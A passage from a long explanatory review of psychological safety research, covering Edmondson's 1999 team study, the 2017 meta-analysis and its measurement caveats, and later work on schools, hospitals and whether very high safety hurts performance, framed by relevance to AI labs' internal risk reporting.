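# Psychological safety research: its evidence, its critics and what it implies for AI labs

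## What psychological safety means, and what research had shown by 2014

Psychological safety is the belief that colleagues in a team or workplace will not embarrass or punish someone for taking an interpersonal risk, such as asking a question, disagreeing with a superior or admitting an error. Organizational researchers developed the idea to explain why some groups discuss their mistakes and learn from them while others doing similar work keep quiet.

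Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, have a particular reason to care about psychological safety, because their own staff may be the first to see a serious risk and outsiders may hear of it only if those staff speak up. *Fostering Ethical Conduct Through Psychological Safety*, by the Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson and her co-authors, makes the general case that psychological safety is essential if people are to speak up about unethical behavior. Almost none of the research took place in AI labs, though, so any lesson for the labs is inferred from other kinds of work.

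### From the individual to the team

The training firm Psych Safety, in *The History of Psychological Safety*, credits the psychologist Carl Rogers with coining the term in 1954. Edgar Schein and Warren Bennis brought it into the study of organizations in 1965. They saw it as part of "unfreezing", the loosening of old habits that must happen before an organization can change. *Psychological Safety* (Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues, 2017), a statistical pooling of earlier studies, traces the concept from their work. In their view, psychological safety lowers the sense of threat and creates a setting that "tolerates failure without retaliation, renunciation, or guilt". People learning a new way of working will be bad at it for a while, and they need to know that this will not count against them.

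In 1990 William Kahn used the idea to answer a different question, why people put themselves fully into their work or hold back. His definition, as Frazier and colleagues quote it, describes people who feel able to bring themselves into their work "without fear of negative consequences to self-image, status, or career". Like Schein and Bennis, he was describing an individual's state of mind, so two people at neighboring desks could differ completely in how safe they felt without either being mistaken.

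Edmondson applied the concept to teams. In a hospital study published in 1996, she had noticed that nurses' expectations about reporting drug errors differed between teams. One nurse told her that you were never afraid to tell the nurse manager, while a nurse on another team in the same hospital said, "You get put on trial!" In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), Edmondson defined team psychological safety as "a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk ...". This belief is mostly tacit. Because the definition requires it to be shared, a team whose members disagree widely about whether it is safe to speak has no common level of psychological safety.

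Frazier and colleagues treat the three definitions as complementary descriptions of the same thing. That is reasonable as a claim about meaning, since all three concern the harm people expect if they make themselves vulnerable. But it leaves open whether a result about teams also holds for individuals or whole companies.

### Trust, cohesion, comfort and low standards

Trust is the related concept that is hardest to distinguish from psychological safety. Researchers usually define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another person's actions. Frazier and colleagues, following a 2004 article by Edmondson, say that I trust you if I give you the benefit of the doubt, and feel psychologically safe if I believe you will give it to me. A new employee might think well of every colleague and still suspect that a naive question would make her look slow. The distinction is clear enough in theory,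 but Edmondson conceded that her data could not conclusively separate the two.

Cohesion is easier to distinguish from psychological safety. A team can be warm and loyal but have little psychological safety, because members of a close-knit group may be especially reluctant to challenge one another. In groupthink, for example, the wish to agree suppresses criticism.

People often confuse psychological safety with comfort or niceness. In a 2025 article on common misconceptions, summarized by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, Edmondson and Michaela Kerrissey stress that it does not mean being nice to avoid arguments. Some of the confusion may go back to the 1999 article itself, which describes a climate where people are "comfortable being themselves". But the definition covers what happens after someone makes an awkward remark, and making the remark may still be unpleasant.

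Psychological safety also does not imply low standards. Edmondson ruled out "a careless sense of permissiveness". In her hospital interviews, a nurse who felt free to report errors explained that mistakes were serious because the drugs were toxic, which her team treated as a reason to tell the manager at once.

### The 1999 study

Edmondson tested the idea at an office furniture maker with about 5,000 employees, which she calls "Office Design Incorporated". Her theory was that psychological safety improves a team's performance only by encouraging what she called learning behavior, such as asking for help, seeking feedback, talking about errors and trying things out. This behavior benefits the whole team, but the person who starts it takes a personal risk, because admitting an error can make someone look incompetent to the people who decide on promotions. If members expect no penalty, they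 should do more of it, and the team should find its problems sooner and perform better.

She first sat in on eight team meetings and held 17 interviews, partly to find wording that employees would recognize. She then surveyed every member of 53 teams, and 427 people from 51 of them replied. The teams worked in sales, production, management and product development, and had existed for between four months and about seven years. For each team, two or three outside managers who received its work separately rated how well it learned and performed. These outside ratings make the results considerably more credible.

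The psychological safety questionnaire had seven statements, which members rated from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 7 ("very accurate"). Three examples:

- "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you."
- "It is safe to take a risk on this team."
- "It is difficult to ask other members of this team for help."

Agreement with the first and third indicates low safety, so Edmondson reversed those scores before averaging. Answers to the seven statements were consistent with one another (a reliability coefficient of 0.82, where 1 is the maximum), although later researchers have criticized the questionnaire on other grounds.

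### How individual answers become a team score

Each member's score is the average of their seven answers, each on a scale from 1 to 7, and the team's score is the average of its members' scores. The team's score describes a shared belief only if the members agree, but it can be calculated even if they don't. In a team of eight, if four members average 7 and the other four average 1, the team scores 4. A team whose members all average 4 gets the same score.

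Researchers therefore check agreement first. Edmondson used the intraclass correlation, which compares the differences among teammates with the differences between teams. It is near 0 when teammates resemble each other no more than people from different teams do, and 1 when teammates answer identically. Psychological safety scored 0.39, the highest of the team measures in the survey, while two individual traits, internal motivation and job involvement, scored 0.03 and 0.04. A person's team was therefore a much better predictor of whether they thought mistakes were held against people than of how driven they felt. Even so, more than half of the variation in psychological safety was among people on the same team.

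Edmondson averaged the answers within each team, so her main analysis had 51 cases, one per team, instead of 427. A study's level of analysis is the unit it measures and compares, such as individuals, teams or whole organizations. The choice affects what one may conclude. Even if teams with higher safety scores discuss more errors, the member who feels safest within a team may not admit the most, because that person may have the fewest to admit. The assumption that a relationship found at one level also holds at another is called homology, and it needs its own evidence.

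### What the numbers showed

Most findings in this field are correlations. A correlation (*r*) measures how closely two quantities move together across a set of cases. It runs from −1 (a perfect straight-line relationship in which one falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to +1 (a perfect straight-line relationship in which both rise together). Its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter. A correlation does not show which quantity causes the other, or whether something else causes both.

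Across the 51 teams, psychological safety correlated with learning behavior at 0.80 when members rated the behavior themselves and at 0.60 when outside managers rated it. Its correlation with team performance was also higher when members rated their own team (0.72) than when outsiders did (0.47). A correlation of 0.72 accounts for about half of the variation in performance ratings, and one of 0.47 for less than a quarter.

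Part of that gap probably arises because the same people filled in both scales in one sitting, and people who feel good about their team tend to rate everything about it highly. The outsiders' figures may also be too low, because outside managers do not always see how a team behaves and so miss some of its learning. Those figures are still substantial, and they are the more convincing evidence.

Edmondson then tested whether learning behavior carries the link from safety to performance, a pattern that statisticians call mediation. The test had three steps:

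1. Teams that reported more learning behavior got higher performance ratings from outsiders.
2. Teams with higher psychological safety reported more learning behavior.
3. She put safety and learning behavior into one regression, a calculation that estimates the contribution of each while holding the other fixed.

When safety was considered alone, each extra point of it went with a performance rating 0.67 points higher. When learning behavior was added to the calculation, the figure for safety dropped to 0.25, which chance could easily have produced, while learning behavior still made a clear contribution of 0.60. This fits the idea that safety helps performance by getting people to ask questions, admit mistakes and experiment. But with only 51 teams, the 0.25 estimate is very imprecise, and safety could well have a small direct effect too.

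Psychological safety explained team learning better than a rival idea, that people speak up when they are confident the team can do something useful with what they say. Edmondson measured this confidence, which she called team efficacy. Adding it to psychological safety did not reliably improve the explanation when members rated their own learning, and improved it only modestly when outsiders rated it. Members seemed to care more about how colleagues would react than about how capable the team was.

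She also looked at what makes teams feel safe. Teams with better access to information, resources and rewards scored higher on safety, and so did teams whose leader was available and coached them, though the evidence for coaching fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both findings rest on answers from a single survey, and she called them tentative. The coaching scale had only three statements, about holding meetings to discuss progress and being available, so it gives managers little idea of what to do.

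### Two teams at the furniture company

Edmondson went back to watch and interview seven of the teams with very high or very low learning scores. One, a self-managed crew that stained furniture parts, kept losing members to other jobs in the plant. When workers at the next stage of production pointed out drips on a part, the crew thanked them and fixed it. One member recalled that under an earlier arrangement they would have looked for something the complainer had done wrong. The crew also showed doubtful parts to outsiders without saying what worried them, to get an unbiased second opinion.

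By contrast, a team that prepared brochures for dealers scored 3.9 for psychological safety. Two other publications teams with the same general task scored 5.0 and 5.9, though outside managers rated the support for all three as roughly the same. One member of the brochure team said that the leader "doesn't want to know if things aren't going well". Members kept to their own assignments, and some planned to leave. Edmondson suspected that open teams could work around limited resources, while closed teams got stuck because nobody would raise the problems that kept them closed.

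These cases make the statistics easier to believe, but they cannot show which way the causation runs. The survey measured teams at only one point in time. Safety may encourage people to speak, and speaking without punishment may make them feel safe. Edmondson thought both probably happen but said that her design could not show it. The study also covered only one company. She expected the benefit of safety to depend on the task, since new information is of little use to a crew on a machine-paced assembly line but very useful to a team designing a new product with no settled idea of what success looks like.

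### Whole firms, and teams that cheat

Baer and Frese (2003), in *Innovation is not enough*, applied the concept of psychological safety to whole firms. They compared 47 mid-sized German companies to see how process innovations, meaning deliberate changes to how a company produces things or delivers services, related to the company's success. They argued that such changes need a climate in which people take initiative and feel safe.

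Baer and Frese found that firms with a stronger climate of psychological safety did better at reaching their goals and also on the change in their return on assets, which is profit relative to what a company owns. The financial measure is a real advance on asking people how well their firm is doing. The two researchers also held earlier return on assets constant, which makes it less likely that firms felt safe merely because they were already profitable. The climate moderated the effect of innovation as well: how strongly new processes went with better performance depended on how safe the firm was. (A moderator changes the strength of a relationship, whereas a mediator, like learning behavior in the furniture study, carries it.)

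Forty-seven firms is a small sample, and firms that differ in climate surely differ in other ways. A company-wide score also averages across teams. Edmondson had found large differences between teams within the same organization, so a company with a respectable average could still contain a group like the brochure team.

The other study gave the first clear sign of a downside. Pearsall and Ellis (2011), in *Thick as Thieves*, studied unethical decisions in 126 teams. Fradera (2011) describes the method in *Psychologically safe teams can incubate bad behaviour*. The participants were 378 management students, in study groups of three that had worked together for months. Each group graded its own coursework against a list of criteria, including one the researchers had planted that the assignment could not have covered. Any group that gave itself credit for that item was cheating. Because the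 researchers observed the cheating directly, it is better evidence than the questionnaire answers that most of the field relies on.

Groups whose members leaned toward utilitarianism, here a tendency to judge an action by its results, cheated more. Groups with a more formalistic outlook, which puts rules and principles first, cheated less. But the utilitarian effect depended almost entirely on psychological safety. Where safety was low, strongly utilitarian groups cheated only slightly more than the rest. Pearsall and Ellis had predicted this, reasoning that somebody has to be the first to suggest cheating out loud, which is an interpersonal risk. One of the statements they used to measure safety, "It is safe to take a risk on this team", came from the 1999 questionnaire.

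The two researchers pointed out that the stakes were low, and student coursework is very different from a company's decisions. But the same mechanism could plausibly operate well beyond the classroom. If safety makes it easier to speak up, it does so for the person who proposes cutting a corner as well as for the one who objects. How a team uses its openness will then depend partly on what its members value.

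### The 2014 review

In *Psychological Safety*, Edmondson and Lei (2014) reviewed the literature from the 1990s to 2012. Their central conclusion, which Frazier and colleagues quote, was that across decades and levels of analysis, psychological safety helps bring about "the willing contribution of ideas and actions to a shared enterprise".

*What is psychological safety?*, a web guide by the company Agility Visual, summarizes the chain of effects that the review described for individuals. Leaders' behavior affects psychological safety, which builds confidence and leads to voice (choosing to speak up with a suggestion or a concern), engagement and knowledge sharing, and eventually to more creative work. For teams, the research followed the 1999 study in treating learning behavior as the route to performance. For organizations, the guide reports that psychological safety is linked to learning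 and good performance, a line of research that Baer and Frese had started. Causal phrases such as "leads to" deserve some caution at all three levels, because much of the evidence was correlational, like that from the furniture company.

Edmondson and Lei also called for research on national culture, since what counts as a risky remark to a superior may differ between countries. Frazier and colleagues report that Edmondson and Lei's review found researchers generally assumed psychological safety works the same way at every level and had hardly tested this. Much of the field's advice to whole companies depended on this homology assumption. Eight years later, Higgins, Dobrow and colleagues (2022) still wrote in *When is psychological safety helpful in organizations?* that little was known about how psychological safety operates at the organization level or when it helps over time.

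## The 2017 meta-analysis and how far its numbers can be trusted

Three years after Edmondson and Lei's narrative review, Frazier and colleagues published a meta-analysis, a method that combines the results of many studies into averages. They started with 457 candidate studies and kept those that measured psychological safety in roughly Edmondson's or Kahn's sense, reported the necessary statistics and did not reuse older data. That left 117 studies containing 136 independent samples, with over 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. The meta-analysis includes Edmondson's study of a furniture company but not Baer and Frese's study of German firms.

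A third of the 117 studies were dissertations, working papers or conference presentations. The researchers sought these out because journals may prefer striking results, so an average of published studies alone could be too high. For each outcome, they averaged the correlations, giving larger samples more weight and counting each sample only once. They kept studies of individuals separate from studies of groups.

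### Correcting for unreliable measurement

Questionnaire answers contain random error, which usually pulls an observed correlation toward zero. Frazier and colleagues therefore report corrected correlations, written ρ, which estimate how strong each correlation would be if both measures were perfectly reliable. The formula is:

ρ = *r* ÷ √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

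The observed correlation between individuals' psychological safety and their task performance averaged 0.35. The meta-analysis gives 0.43, which is the result of correcting 0.35 for measurement error if both measures have a reliability of 0.81 (0.35 ÷ √(0.81 × 0.81) = 0.43). That reliability is the average for safety questionnaires in a 2024 preprint by Liu, Ein and colleagues, *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety*. Squaring the correlations shows that safety accounts for about 18% of the variation in performance with the correction and 12% without it.

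The correction removes only the effect of random error. If people who like their workplace give generous answers to every question, the observed correlation will be too high, and dividing it by 0.81 makes the excess larger.

These are the corrected correlations for the outcomes that matter most here:

| Outcome | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Learning behavior | 0.62 (15 samples) | 0.52 (21 samples) |
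| Information sharing | 0.52 (19 samples) | 0.50 (9 samples) |
| Task performance | 0.43 (18 samples) | 0.29 (33 samples) |
| Voice | 0.31 (8 samples) | No estimate |

The weaker correlations with performance fit Edmondson's theory that psychological safety improves performance only through learning. The corrected correlation between safety and creativity, a benefit companies often hope for, was only 0.13 among individuals.

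### Suggesting an improvement and warning of harm

Voice is the outcome closest to warning of a risk. Its correlation of 0.31 with psychological safety accounts for about 10% of the variation in how much people speak up. There were too few studies of groups to calculate a group-level correlation, so the meta-analysis cannot show whether teams with more psychological safety raise more concerns than other teams. Frazier and colleagues also define voice as making suggestions for improvement, and a person who readily suggests a better meeting schedule may still hesitate to say that a product is dangerous.

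Liang, Farh and Farh (2012) distinguished two kinds of speaking up, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2013). Promotive voice means offering new ideas for improvement, and prohibitive voice means raising concerns about practices, incidents or behavior that could harm the organization. Both challenge the way things are done. Listeners can easily see the good intention behind a suggestion, but a warning may sound like complaining or make them defensive.

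The three researchers surveyed 239 employees in China and their supervisors. They compared three possible reasons for speaking up: psychological safety, a felt obligation to bring about constructive change, and employees' sense of their own worth in the organization. All three were associated with more warnings and more suggestions. Safety was the strongest predictor of warnings, while felt obligation was a strong predictor of suggestions. Safety was also more closely linked to both among people who felt obliged to improve things. That makes sense, since an employee who expects no punishment still needs a reason to speak.

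It's only one study, but it suggests that a general figure for voice could understate how much safety matters for warnings. Employees may also have good reason to be careful about giving warnings. *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms* (Chamberlin, Newton and Lepine, 2017) found that promotive voice goes with better job performance and prohibitive voice with worse. Perhaps managers mark down people who bring bad news, or perhaps people in badly run units both perform worse and have more to warn about.

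Saying little also differs from holding something back. A quiet person may have no concerns to raise, and someone who makes many suggestions may still keep a serious worry private. In *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) argued that voice (speaking up) and silence (holding back) are separate behaviors. They found that psychological safety was more strongly related to silence, while voice was more strongly related to whether people thought they could have an impact. They found the same pattern in a second study that followed people over six months.

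Two other meta-analyses found relationships in the same direction. Capezio, Barends and colleagues (2024) list both in *Psychological safety: An evidence review*, written for the CIPD, a professional body for human resources. Chamberlin and her co-authors found a correlation of 0.24 between safety and voice, and a 2022 meta-analysis by Hao and colleagues found one of −0.49 between safety and silence. The second figure may be more relevant to an organization worried about hidden risks, because the danger is that someone has noticed a problem and is keeping it to themselves.

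### How much the performance figure depends on the study

The studies of individual task performance found quite different results, which makes their average less useful. Frazier and colleagues calculated that chance differences between samples explained only about 7% of the variation in the studies' correlations. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 75% suggests that other differences between the studies matter.

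The link between psychological safety and task performance may depend on national culture. The researchers divided countries by uncertainty avoidance, meaning how threatened people feel by ambiguity at work. In 13 samples from low-scoring countries, which include the United States and China, safety had a corrected correlation of 0.29 with task performance. In four samples from high-scoring countries, such as Germany and Japan, the correlation was 0.78. Four samples are too few to show that culture is the cause. Still, the headline figure of 0.43 combines two very different results, and 0.29 is probably the better guide for an American company.

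How researchers measured performance made an even bigger difference. The corrected correlation for individuals was 0.40 when they used someone's judgment, such as a supervisor's rating, but only 0.07 when they used an objective measure, such as course results. A correlation of 0.07 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in performance. Personal impressions may inflate the 0.40 figure. But objective measures can miss things that safety might improve, such as helping a colleague or catching an error early, so 0.07 may be too low an estimate of what safety contributes.

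The paper is also inconsistent about this gap. Its text gives a lower correlation for objective measures (0.07 against 0.40), but the sign of the coefficient in its regression table, which holds other features of the studies constant, implies that their correlations are higher. This could be a coding slip, or the gap could really reverse after those adjustments. Either way, readers should not rely heavily on its exact size.

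Among individuals, the corrected correlation between safety and task performance was also much higher in published studies (0.54) than in unpublished ones (0.19). Publication bias, in which studies with weak results go unpublished, would produce such a gap. But some unpublished studies may have been of lower quality, and poor measurement can also produce low correlations. Citizenship behaviors, meaning helpful acts outside a person's formal duties, showed a smaller gap in the same direction (0.35 against 0.26). Frazier and colleagues found the pattern "particularly concerning" because it affected the outcomes that researchers study most.

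The results for groups are more reassuring. The type of performance measure made almost no difference, and the gap between published and unpublished studies was not statistically significant, though it ran in the same direction. The group correlation of 0.29 comes from more samples than the individual one. It explains about 8% of the variation in performance, which is modest but useful if the relationship is causal.

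### When the same person answers both questions

Only 13% of the correlations that Frazier and colleagues collected were between measures from different sources, such as an employee's rating of safety and a supervisor's rating of performance. About 35% were between measures taken at different times. The rest are especially open to common-method bias, which inflates a correlation when the same people supply both measures, often in the same survey.

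Some correlations were much smaller when the two ratings came from different people or were collected at different times. For groups, the corrected correlation between psychological safety and good relations with the leader was 0.44 when the same people rated both and 0.15 when different people did. For individuals, the corrected correlation between psychological safety and job satisfaction was 0.54 when people answered both sets of questions at once and 0.25 when there was a gap between them. The researchers could test the effect of using different sources for seven relationships and found a significant difference in only three. For some other relationships, nobody had collected data from different sources.

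Overall, effects were 27% higher in studies that measured both variables from the same source on the same occasion than in studies that used different sources and different occasions. At that rate, a correlation of 0.38 in the first kind of study would be about 0.30 in the second.

Frazier and colleagues called common-method bias "a major concern", but they did not think it fully explained the correlations. When the measures came from different people at different times, the correlations were smaller but still moderate and statistically significant. Frazier and colleagues also pointed out that using separate sources can make a correlation too low. If an employee's sense of safety depends on how she sees her manager, her own description of the manager is the right measure, and someone else's may not reflect her view. This is a fair defense for leadership, but it works less well for performance,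 where the aim is to learn how well people work rather than how well they think they work.

The researchers also tested whether psychological safety explains anything that related measures don't, since a happy workplace could raise all of them together. For citizenship behaviors, adding safety to a measure of how well employees got on with their leader explained another 5% of the variation, while adding the leader measure to safety explained another 10%. Safety therefore seems to add some information of its own, though less than the leader measure in this comparison.

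### Do individuals and groups show the same pattern?

The meta-analysis also provided the first broad test of the homology assumption. Frazier and colleagues compared correlations for individuals and groups across 13 relationships, each with at least three studies at each level. None of the differences was statistically significant. The outcomes and causes most strongly correlated with psychological safety for individuals also tended to be the most strongly correlated for groups. They concluded that the relationships had the same direction and size at both levels.

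There is good evidence that the correlations run in the same direction for groups and individuals, but the claim that they are similar in size goes too far. A test can fail to find a difference because there isn't one or because the data are too imprecise to show it. For task performance, the estimated difference between groups and individuals was −0.01, with a standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty) of 0.07. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors either side, from −0.15 to 0.13. The true correlation for groups could therefore be the same as for individuals, or lower by 0.15, which is about the gap between 0.43 and 0.29 in the table above.

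To show that the two are equal for practical purposes, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference matters and then rule out anything larger. If a difference of 0.10 matters, these data can't rule it out.

The 13 relationships did not include voice, because there was no group estimate to compare. The test also did not cover whole organizations, so a company that reads the meta-analysis as evidence about its overall culture is assuming something Frazier and colleagues did not examine. They also could not tell whether a person's own sense of safety matters more than the team's shared belief, because that requires measuring both in the same people.

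### What the questionnaires measure

All 217 studies in the review by Liu and colleagues relied on self-report questionnaires, in which people described their own sense of safety. More than half of the samples used Edmondson's 1999 scale or an adaptation of it. Self-report suits a belief, which an observer can't see directly, but it makes the quality of the questions very important.

The average reliability of 0.81 measures internal consistency, which is how much people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with the others. Consistency is useful, but a consistent questionnaire can still measure the wrong thing. If seven statements all pick up how much someone likes their team, the answers will be very consistent. Liu and colleagues found little other evidence that the questionnaires were reliable or valid, and about 85% of the studies did nothing to validate the scale they used.

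Only six studies reported test-retest reliability, which measures how similar people's answers are when they take the same survey again. The results ranged from 0.27 to 0.98 and averaged 0.66. Frazier and colleagues cite the 0.27 figure from Liang, Farh and Farh, whose participants answered six weeks apart. Such a low figure could reflect real change rather than bad questions, since a new manager or one humiliating meeting could change how safe someone feels within six weeks. Even so, a single survey may be a poor guide to how safe the same person will feel when they discover a problem two months later.

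It also shows how much the corrected correlations depend on assumptions. If both measures in the earlier example had a reliability of 0.66 instead of 0.81, the observed 0.35 would become 0.53. That correction would be right only if the changes between the two occasions were random error, but some changes in psychological safety are probably real.

Liu and colleagues rated most of the scales "good" overall but found Edmondson's the least rigorous of those they compared. Their scoring considered how later researchers had used each scale, including whether they had altered it, so the low rating is partly a criticism of those researchers.

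### Does safety cause any of this?

Frazier and colleagues said they could not make strong claims about cause, because most of their studies measured everything at one point in time.

The CIPD review graded studies on this question from AA, for pooled randomized controlled studies, down to D, for a one-time survey. Most of the 89 studies it included got a D, and only eight reached B or higher. The reviewers called the overall quality "rather low" and said they could not confirm a causal relationship.

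The 2017 meta-analysis received a B, with a note that it includes some studies that followed people over time. That grade seems a little generous, because most of its material came from one-time surveys, and a meta-analysis of such surveys gets a C on the same scale.

The review's summary also overstates its evidence. It lists "employee voice/silence" among the outcomes that meta-analyses strongly associate with psychological safety, defining a strong association as a correlation above 0.5. The meta-analyses in its appendix give correlations of 0.24 for voice and −0.49 for silence.

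A few studies did use random assignment. In an experiment by Ashauer and Macan (2013), which the CIPD review graded A, 213 students worked in teams of three. Some team leaders set goals about mastering the task, while others set goals about performing well or set no goals. Teams with mastery goals reported considerably more psychological safety, and because the goals were assigned at random, this is good evidence that goals affect safety. Safety then correlated at 0.51 with learning behavior and at 0.23 with the quality of the team's work. But the experimenters didn't randomly assign safety, so these two figures are only correlations, and mastery goals could have improved learning directly.

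The CIPD reviewers found no study that quantified the effect of deliberately trying to make staff feel safer, which is what a company would most like to know. They also cite O'Donovan and McAuliffe's 2020 review of healthcare programs, in which some programs brought improvements, others did not, and few had objective outcome measures.

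## Tests since 2022: whole organizations, high levels and actual harm

Nine years after the 2014 review, Edmondson surveyed the field again with Derrick Bransby. *Psychological Safety Comes of Age* (Edmondson and Bransby, 2023) identified four dominant themes in recent research: getting things done, learning behaviors, improving the work experience, and leadership. Edmondson's 1999 furniture study had included performance, learning and leadership. The work experience goes beyond that study, whose theory concerned what teams learn and produce rather than how people feel about their jobs.

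Edmondson and Bransby concluded that psychological safety plays important roles in helping organizations learn and perform "in dynamic environments". This limits the claim to changing work. Edmondson had likewise expected little benefit on a machine-paced assembly line. Their review sorted studies by theme, which does not make the studies stronger, and most studies in this field are one-time surveys. Edmondson was also judging a field she had done more than anyone to build.

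*Psychological safety and patient safety* (Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues, 2025) lists several research gaps that the two reviewers conceded. Researchers knew little about how to create psychological safety, what part ordinary team members play in it, how it changes over time, or when a company should step in. They had also done too little work outside Western countries.

Later studies have examined how psychological safety changes over time. Bransby, Kerrissey and Edmondson (2025), in *Paradise Lost (and Restored?)*, analyzed data from over 10,000 healthcare workers. According to Psych Safety, people in their first year reported more psychological safety than longer-serving colleagues, but lost that advantage as they stayed. By contrast, *Psychological Safety Among K-12 Educators* (2024) found that staff members' psychological safety was typically stable over four years in 20 rural American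 schools. The two findings are compatible if most of the decline comes early. An employer that surveys only recent hires may therefore overestimate how safe its staff feel.

### Whole organizations

Baer and Frese provided some early evidence about whole companies, but they studied only 47 German firms. Higgins and colleagues studied 545 public schools in New York City, using more than 170,000 survey responses from teachers over three years, or roughly 100 per school per year. They also measured felt accountability, the sense that one will have to answer for one's results.

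The outcome was whether each school met Adequate Yearly Progress, a federal target based largely on test results. The researchers controlled for the school's earlier performance, its students' backgrounds and its physical safety, according to slides by Higgins that the Wexner Foundation published. These controls make it less likely that the results simply reflect which schools had easier students to teach.

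Schools where teachers reported more psychological safety were less likely to meet the target, while those where teachers felt more accountable were more likely to. Schools did best over time when they combined relatively low psychological safety with relatively high accountability, which Higgins and colleagues had not expected.

It also conflicts with a grid that Edmondson often uses, with psychological safety on one axis and accountability for demanding goals on the other. High safety without accountability gives a "comfort zone", and accountability without safety gives anxiety. In *Psychological Safety Does Not Equal "Anything Goes"*, she calls the quadrant that is high on both "the place to be", because people there have the difficult conversations that lead to progress. But in the New York data, the schools closest to the anxiety quadrant did best.

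Higgins and colleagues suggested that the explanation lies in what teachers pay attention to. Teachers who feel safe but not accountable may talk freely about things that don't improve students' results, in what the researchers call a "complaining zone". Teachers who also feel accountable are more likely to use that freedom to focus on their teaching. This is plausible, but it does more to explain why safety doesn't help by itself than why less safety should be best when accountability is already high.

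In slides that predate the published article, Higgins described the combination more favorably, writing that psychological safety has "an accelerating effect" on the benefit of accountability. In the published abstract, the best combination includes relatively low safety. Both could be true if safer schools gained faster but started further behind. Still, the difference in emphasis is a reason not to rely too heavily on this one interaction.

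Psych Safety has published a reply to the study. The firm sells training and consultancy in psychological safety, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but several of its objections are good ones:

- **"Low" was not very low.** The schools in the low-safety condition scored 2.6 on a four-point scale, which is about the middle if the scale runs from 1 to 4. The study therefore compares moderate with high psychological safety, and cannot show that frightened teachers get better results.
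- **The target was crude.** A school that barely passed counted the same as one that passed easily. Higgins and colleagues acknowledged that the measure was controversial.
- **Teachers mostly work alone.** Edmondson's theory concerns people who depend on one another's information. A teacher behind a classroom door has less need of a colleague's warning than a nurse or an engineer does.

Psych Safety also objects that psychological safety is a theory of learning and was never meant to predict test results. This objection is less convincing, because in Edmondson's theory learning improves performance, and advocates cite performance data when the data are favorable. Test scores leave out much of what schools do, but they are not self-reports.

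*Where the two shall meet*, an earlier study of the same school system by Weiner and Higgins, found a more positive result for a different outcome, students' emotional engagement. It compared the engagement of 130,000 students in 225 schools with about 9,000 teachers' views of their professional culture. Higgins's slides summarize the finding as more engaged students where adults feel psychologically safe. Teachers and students answered separately, which avoids common-method bias. A climate that makes a school more trusting may not be the one that helps it reach a testing threshold.

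### A private feeling or a shared one?

A school's average still doesn't show whether people act on their own sense of safety or on a belief they share with colleagues. Frazier and colleagues had left this question open, but Domingo, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) tested it in *I Feel Safe, Do We?* with 478 healthcare professionals in 78 hospital units.

The researchers divided psychological safety into a unit part and a personal part. If a nurse rates it at 6 in a unit that averages 4, the unit part is 4 and the personal part is the extra 2. The researchers could then test which part changed the relationship between psychological empowerment (feeling that one's work matters and that one has the skill and freedom to do it) and each person's later performance.

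The link between empowerment and performance depended on the unit's level of psychological safety, not on whether a nurse felt safer than her colleagues. In units with relatively high safety, people who felt more empowered performed better, while in units with relatively low safety, they performed worse. One possible reason is that empowered people take initiative, and colleagues in unsafe units punish them for it.

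This result is evidence against treating individual and group results as interchangeable, although the homology test in the 2017 meta-analysis suggested they were similar. It also supports defining psychological safety as a shared belief, as Edmondson does. But the units averaged only about six participants each, and the outcome was job performance. Domingo and colleagues did not test whether people warn of danger, or whether a whole hospital's climate matters in the way a unit's does.

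Individual answers still matter despite this finding. The leadership-training organization CCL (2022) warns that an average can hide one member who feels unsafe. If that member is also the only one who has noticed a fault, the others feeling safe may not help.

### Can there be too much psychological safety?

In *The limits of psychological safety*, Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli (2023) argued that moderate psychological safety improves people's performance of their assigned duties but that high levels reduce it, particularly in routine work, a pattern known as an inverted U. They also argued that collective accountability, a group's shared responsibility for results, can prevent the decline.

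Peter Cappelli explained the reasoning to Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's magazine, and advised managers that "good enough is good enough". When safety is very high, he said, people may expect no serious consequences for bad work. They may also focus on the few creative parts of a job instead of the routine parts that matter more. He gave the example of a nurse, who should follow the standard protocol every time she gives medicine rather than experiment.

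The paper reports five studies:

| Study | Sample | How the researchers measured performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 474 employees in 11 knowledge-based companies | Supervisors' ratings |
| 2 | 301 nurses in one hospital | Appraisal ratings |
| 3 | 365 employees in biomedical start-ups | Supervisors' ratings |
| 4 | 82 work units | Supervisors' ratings of each unit's proficiency |
| 5 | A retail chain, 800 store-years | Secret shoppers' service scores and revenue per hour |

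The paper's strengths include its range of workplaces and its use of performance measures that did not come from the employees. The main dispute is whether the curve turns down. Psych Safety's critique, also titled *The Limits of Psychological Safety*, argues that the published statistics do not establish a downturn.

The evidence for the curve comes mainly from kernel regularized least squares, a method that estimates a curve's shape from the data instead of assuming a straight line. The researchers plotted the slope, which is how much predicted performance changes with a small increase in psychological safety. If the slope drops from 0.3 to 0.1, performance is still rising, but more slowly. Performance falls only where the slope is below zero.

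According to Psych Safety, three of the studies give a percentile at which the slope turned negative, and in each it was the 97th or higher. The slope was positive between average safety and that point. In a sample of 474 people, only about 14 are above the 97th percentile. Psych Safety also says that the paper reports no test or margin of error for the downturn. The method also pulls its predictions toward the sample average when they are far from most of the data. If high-safety employees perform better than average, that pull alone could make the curve bend down at the end.

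Sources give different percentiles for the turning point. Fortune (2023) reported that performance among the 474 employees faltered beyond the 80th percentile, and an earlier version of Psych Safety's critique gave the paper's turning points as the 80th to the 97th. The difference matters because a fifth of employees are above the 80th percentile and only 3% are above the 97th. Some of the disagreement may come from confusing the point where the slope starts to shrink with the point where it becomes negative.

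Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli also ran regressions with a squared term, a standard way to look for a curve:

performance = *a* + *b* × safety + *c* × safety²

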